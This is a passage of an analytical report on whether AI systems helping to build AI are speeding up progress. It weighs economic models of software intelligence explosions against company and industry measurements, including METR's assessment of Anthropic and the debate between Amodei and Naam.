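Suppose Google spends the 1% it saved on training Gemini for longer. Researchers can estimate the improvement from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the slope at about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute), so

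change in index = 6.5 × ln(1.01) ≈ 0.065 points

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Gaining one point would take about 15 savings of 1%, and gaining 16 would take about 250. The slope comes from comparing different models. If developers with more compute also tend to have better methods, the effect of compute alone is even smaller.

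An improvement of 0.065 points would help the next search very little. By Cunningham and colleagues' highest estimate, one point makes AI research about 9% more productive, so 0.065 points make it about 0.6% more productive. A search that would have found another 1% gain would then find 1.006%. The first gain therefore adds only 0.006 percentage points to the next, so k = 0.006.

Spending the saved compute on searching for further gains would add little. A 1% saving on the first phase of Beam's training is about 32,000 GPU-hours, enough for two searches as large as Prime Intellect's on the NanoGPT speedrun, but a company that can afford such a training run could run those searches without the saving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If all of those experiments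 needed 1% less compute, OpenAI could run about 1% more of them, and a search that finds gains in proportion to the compute it uses would find 1.01% instead of 1%.

These small numbers don't reflect that faster training code helps in every later round, not only the next one. An extra 0.006% in each of a hundred rounds adds up to 0.6% if later gains are no harder to find than earlier ones, but they usually are harder. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on whether the lasting benefit of each gain outweighs the growing difficulty of finding more. Economic models address this question.

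### Engineers' time

The labour saved could speed up training much more than the direct gain does. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, but it reportedly turned months of kernel engineering into days. Suppose an engineer who used to finish four such projects a year can now finish forty. If each project cuts training time by 1%, training time falls by 33% in a year instead of 4%.

That calculation assumes that forty separate 1% savings are still available and that every part of a project speeds up equally. Amdahl's law applies to research projects too. A project might take 60 working days, with 40 spent writing and tuning code, 5 choosing the problem and designing the test, and 15 waiting for experiments. If an agent cuts the coding to one day, the project takes 21 days and is 2.9 times as fast. A better agent could save at most one more day of coding, and any further gain would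 have to come from the other two stages.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people would spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets direction while Claude did the rest. But if people still have to do 5% of the original work at their old speed, research can become at most 20 times as fast. Going beyond that would require Claude to take over some of the direction-setting or people to do it faster.

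AlphaEvolve produced both the 1% gain in training speed and the labour saving, and the saving did not result from the gain. The saving creates feedback only when the engineers use the time they saved to improve AlphaEvolve or Gemini, or when they find other speedups that lead to a better model.

### Forethought's models of automated research

Many economic models of AI progress build on a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which the rate of discovery depends on research labour and on how much researchers have already discovered. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this kind of model to a future in which AI systems do all the research on AI software. "Software" here includes algorithms, training data and everything else except the chips, whose number and speed stay fixed.

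In this scenario, software that is twice as good can do twice as much research on the same chips. The outcome depends on a number called r, the returns to research:

r = number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles

Total research effort means everything done so far, not the effort per year. Suppose it amounts to one unit, and the AI workforce now does one unit a year. Total effort then doubles after a year. If r = 2, software has doubled twice in that time, so the workforce is four times as productive. It needs only six months to double total effort again, and three months for the next doubling. If r = 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as productive, and the next two doublings take about 17 months and two years. At r = 1, each takes a year. (This simplified example updates the workforce only after each doubling.)

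Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1. The parameter r differs from k, which compares the size of one gain with the next and does not measure total research effort.

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, one analysis found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computing degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives r = 28/7 = 4, though Eth and Davidson consider the assumptions behind it questionable. For AI software, they estimate that r is about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 after allowing for the fixed number of chips.

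Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, reach a median of 1.2 through a series of adjustments:

| Evidence or adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models, compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after pretraining | 4 |
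| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to try new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Gains become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value comes directly from data on AI research. The adjustment for more capable models doubles r, based on estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this adjustment, r would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. To account for this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

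They also assume a large jump at the start. In their scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast as a person. Surveys of AI researchers and simple models suggest to them that software would then improve 2 to 32 times as fast as before, with a median of 8. After that, each doubling of software changes the time needed for the next one:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

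The parameter p describes how much research speeds up when labour is added. At its median value of 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers working in parallel makes research 1.23 times as fast. With r = 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls as software approaches a physical limit, which they estimate is 6 to 16 years away at the recent pace of AI progress. With every parameter at its median, r drops below 1 after about eight doublings. By then, the doubling time has fallen only from about 11 days to 10, and it lengthens afterward. In this case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from compounding. Compounding becomes important when r starts well above 1 and the limit is far away.

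Across many simulations with different parameters, they find about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the money that better AI can earn, which both Forethought models leave out. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and links between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The infinite result mainly shows that the model has no built-in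 limit, and the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which hasn't happened yet.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that AI does all the research. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating with today's mix of people and AI, without more researchers or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of efficiency on capabilities > 1

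The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the return 1. They take the efficiency figure from a 2024 study of language models and the effort figure from estimates that AI companies' staff and the world's supply of AI chips have each grown about threefold a year.

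The effect of efficiency on capabilities is the slope of 6.5 from the Epoch index. If an improvement works equally well at every scale, making an algorithm 1% more efficient should help about as much as adding 1% more training compute.

The condition then requires the remaining quantity to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points gained since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero, and got about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4.

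Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. To meet the condition, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. An engineer's productivity can rise by more than total research output, because research also needs compute and time for experiments.

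But the conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, including improvements made after pretraining, grows tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, or a productivity gain of about 3.2 times over the 16 points, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth fully would raise the figure for research effort and lower the return.

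In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI systems became much more useful for research, so the latest point may have added more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish their spending on staff, experiments and coding agents, which would replace some of the guesses.

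An acceleration could also be narrow. Coding agents may get much better at speeding up programs, where a test can score every attempt, but not much better at work that is hard to check. Faster training code could then lead to still faster training code, while the finished models improved more slowly at everything else.

### Limited efficiency and less arithmetic

Better kernels and execution schedules can at most bring a training run up to its chips' peak speed, so feedback that depends on them must fade as the code approaches that limit. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A growth spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the process, and the unimproved parts limit the total gain (Amdahl's law).

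Methods that need less arithmetic can speed up training much more than better use of the chips can. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, while better use of the chips could have sped up Beam's training by a factor of at most 4.8. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI systems able to do all AI research will need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in 30 years of learning. They think software could eventually become more efficient than the brain, but say their figures for this involve a lot of guesswork.

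This leaves room for much larger gains but doesn't show that AI systems will find them. AlphaEvolve's rule for Gemini, Meta's kernels and CATWILD's compiler settings all made the same training calculation run faster. The 700-fold reduction came largely from years of human research.

### Harder finds and more search

The easiest improvements usually come first. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Agents can supply that effort, but they may not be able to use it well. In Qu and colleagues' kernel search, for example, most of the effort went into small improvements.

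Davidson and Houlden's model accounts for the loss from parallel work. In it, 30 times as many AI researchers make software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because some repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast multiplies the speed of progress by another 5.5. Together, 900 times as much labour makes progress about 15 times as fast. These figures rest on judgement, because Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the size of the loss from parallel work.

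Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because more agents and compute also bring more loss and repetition. In an Epoch AI report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell similarly argues that the limits of parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI systems have taken over research.

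More search can still produce acceleration if the workforce grows quickly enough to make up for these losses. In Forethought's models, this condition is r above 1. But a developer can't meet it just by starting more copies of the same agent, because more copies need more chips unless the software improves.

### Waiting for the next model

Google has to finish training a better Gemini before that model can improve AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues say this feedback takes months. If each model takes four months and k = 1.1, the 26 rounds needed to triple training speed would take almost nine years.

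A new architecture usually requires a new training run, but developers can make some improvements in the middle of a run, such as switching to a faster kernel that gives the same result or to better code for recovering from failures. These changes shorten the current model's training, as Beam's mid-run fixes did. A model can also start to help before its own training ends. OpenAI used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the training of the final version.

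Software gains can also shorten later training runs. Eth and Davidson describe a two-month run whose software becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a stronger model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and their results hardly changed.

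That version assumes developers can keep shortening their runs as progress speeds up. A developer who instead uses all the saved time to train larger models will wait just as long for each new one. The wait for a new model may matter less than the length of a pretraining run suggests, because current models also improve without full retraining, through fine-tuning and better software around them.

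### Too little compute for experiments

Agents can suggest ideas much faster than a fixed number of chips can test them, so how much they speed up progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that more labour always helps, however little compute each researcher has. If progress instead requires ideas and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, 900 times as much labour could barely speed it up.

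The evidence on how well researchers can make up for having less compute is weak. Researchers interviewed for the *AI 2027* forecast thought they would make progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that careful thinking can replace many experiments, but it is only their opinion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute, using changes in the prices of both, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

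Experiments that use less compute would ease the compute shortage. If training code becomes twice as fast, the same chips can test twice as many ideas in the same time, as long as the experiments don't get larger. Agents could also find bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT‑4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

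But some discoveries may depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If researchers found many past improvements because they had more compute each year, progress with a fixed number of chips would be slower than the historical record suggests. Small experiments can also exaggerate a gain. Muon's advantage over AdamW, for example, was smaller on larger models.

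## What company-wide and industry-wide measurements show

If each AI-made gain did a lot to produce the next, AI development as a whole should speed up, not just particular kernels and training runs. A developer's yearly gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would grow, for example from 15 points to 20 and then 30. A steady gain of 15 points a year would also lead to much better models, but progress would not be accelerating.

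Most published figures measure how much of the work AI systems do, and few measure the rate of progress. AI systems' share of the work can rise a lot without progress speeding up.

### Shares of code and research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Compounding would raise this share, but so would the one-time adoption of a useful tool. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop reflecting further acceleration.

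The amount of code has no such limit. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. By mid-2026, programmers and their agents were on pace to save about 14 billion sets of changes a year on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, up from one billion in 2025. The amount of useful software almost certainly hasn't grown that much.

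In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completes none of them autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so any bias in Claude's ratings of its own contribution would affect the result.

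The share of research that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because the work it leads still takes time and supervision.

The rise from under 1% to 26% took six months. Benjamin Todd, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from this that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with perhaps nearly full automation by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over, which Anthropic's tests of research judgement give some reason to doubt. The company picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn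 and asked Claude models for a better next step. A separate Claude judge rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, as better than the researcher's step in 51% of cases. For Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, the figure was 64%. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

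### What Anthropic's staff report

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people, Anthropic's researchers reported a median fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

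The answers tripled in seven months, which is consistent with strong compounding. But the October figures come from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR considers them very weak evidence, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and framing, and noted that respondents to such questions tend to be poorly calibrated.

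Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, the overall speedup could be modest. Suppose that half the time in a research project used to go to work that staff now do 12 times as fast, and the other half went to waiting for experiments and other work that AI hasn't sped up. By Amdahl's law, the whole project is then 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

### Anthropic's twofold test

A more direct test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration, meaning that a company makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Anthropic applies this test to itself. Its August 2026 public risk report described a speedup from AI that was significant but not yet twofold. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi, and the later card for the smaller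 Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times.

Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of its August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

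METR could read the confidential report because Anthropic had invited it to study the question from inside the company. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined benchmark scores of unreleased models, training compute, headcount and the use of AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up a whole company's progress.

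METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

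METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and AI's contribution has grown since then.

Taken literally, these figures put the acceleration due to AI just below the threshold of 2. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times as fast. The same calculation gives about 1.2 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. This uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so it is unclear from these figures whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold.

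The figure of 1.8 also gives a rough estimate of the feedback's strength. If each gain leads to another k times as large, feedback multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − k), so an acceleration of 1.8 times corresponds to a k of about 0.44. Using a 1% saving in training time to train the same model for longer gives a k of only 0.006, and presumably most of the difference comes from Claude's work for researchers. But k could be higher than 0.44 if the pace is still rising, and one year of data isn't enough to tell whether it is.

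### How solid the doubling is

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

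Still, METR had little obvious reason to exaggerate. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The index is a bigger problem. It covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI systems improve fastest, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different reasonable ways of analysing the scores give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

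The same article reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

The published findings do not separate faster training from other kinds of help. Claude may find a better kernel, fix a crashed job, write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or clean up data, any of which can raise a model's score. METR saw Anthropic's records of compute utilisation and algorithmic efficiency, which could help separate these effects, but its published conclusions include no figures for either.

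### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI set this goal and measured the result itself. Reaching it shows a level of ability but not how quickly that ability is growing.

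OpenAI's data on how its models perform in daily research are more informative about growth. If progress were speeding up, the length of the tasks the models can complete without help should double in less and less time. Naam found no such trend. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and the July results were similar to the average for the whole period.

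This is compatible with the research intern because the intern has human help. An agent that often fails at short tasks when left alone can still finish several days' worth of work if somebody corrects it along the way.

Benchmarks suggest that models can complete much longer tasks. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five more points on its index correspond to a doubling of the task length that METR measures on programming tasks. Naam calculates from this that GPT‑5.6 Sol should succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, 16 times as long as OpenAI's 15 minutes. He accepts that the tasks differ, but thinks this doesn't fully explain such a large gap.

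The flat result may partly reflect how researchers use the models. As models improve, people give them vaguer and harder problems, even among tasks that an experienced colleague could finish in 15 minutes, so the success rate on those tasks could stay the same while the models get better. In Anthropic's figures, by contrast, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, a Claude model judged those sessions, and the mix of tasks changes there too.

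In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added data up to October. It reports that OpenAI's task length had grown much more slowly since June than forecasts and benchmarks implied, and that Google's data also show shorter tasks in real work. Anthropic hasn't published data detailed enough for the same comparison.

### Why industry figures can't isolate AI's part

The Epoch index should show an acceleration most clearly, because it compares models from all developers on one scale. Since 2024, the best score has risen at a roughly steady rate of 14 to 16 points a year. GPT‑5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT‑6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the score would have risen about 30 points over those 13 months instead of 17.

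An acceleration on the index would not prove that AI caused it either. According to Epoch AI, the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code ten months later, and Claude wrote very little of the company's code before then. Something other than coding agents must have caused most of that acceleration.

AI could be contributing to progress even if the index is steady. If progress stays constant while staff, chips and spending all grow rapidly, each point must be getting harder to gain. AI's help could be large and still offset only part of that difficulty. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that supports this view. They find that progress has accelerated but each unit has cost more than the last, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are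 probably becoming harder to find.

Measurements of algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given quality, come closer to measuring the effect of better methods. If AI were finding better methods faster, efficiency would grow by a larger factor each year. But the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from threefold to tenfold a year. Because these gains multiply, doubling a pace of threefold a year makes it ninefold (3 × 3), which is still within that range, so a doubling could go undetected in these estimates. Efficiency also improves when people have more chips for experiments, so even a clear rise would not show that AI was the cause.

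### The dispute between Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems building AI had sped up progress since the summer, and called on the industry to slow down. Naam answers that AI has become much more capable but has not started to improve faster. He estimates that the feedback from AI building AI would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate implies a shortfall of less than a factor of two.

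Amodei and Naam are partly looking at different models. Amodei can see Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. thezvi concedes that someone who sees only the public models could reasonably find a single jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate. Naam's conclusion is therefore a fair reading of the public evidence, but METR's report makes it less convincing as a description of Anthropic.

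They also disagree about what today's agents can become. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in less time but does much less to help them solve harder problems. Noahpinion contrasts Naam's view with that of Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer who covers AI. Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI systems went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. He argues that in both fields, a system can practise on thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check. This is true of a kernel or a short training run, but a large training run takes weeks to produce a result.

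METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion and changed its mind several times about particular bottlenecks. A more direct test will come when Anthropic or its competitors release models as strong as Anthropic's unreleased ones. If the unreleased models are as far ahead as Anthropic's internal scores suggest, the public index should then rise by clearly more than 16 points a year. If it doesn't, much of the measured doubling probably came from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks or from an unusually slow starting period.
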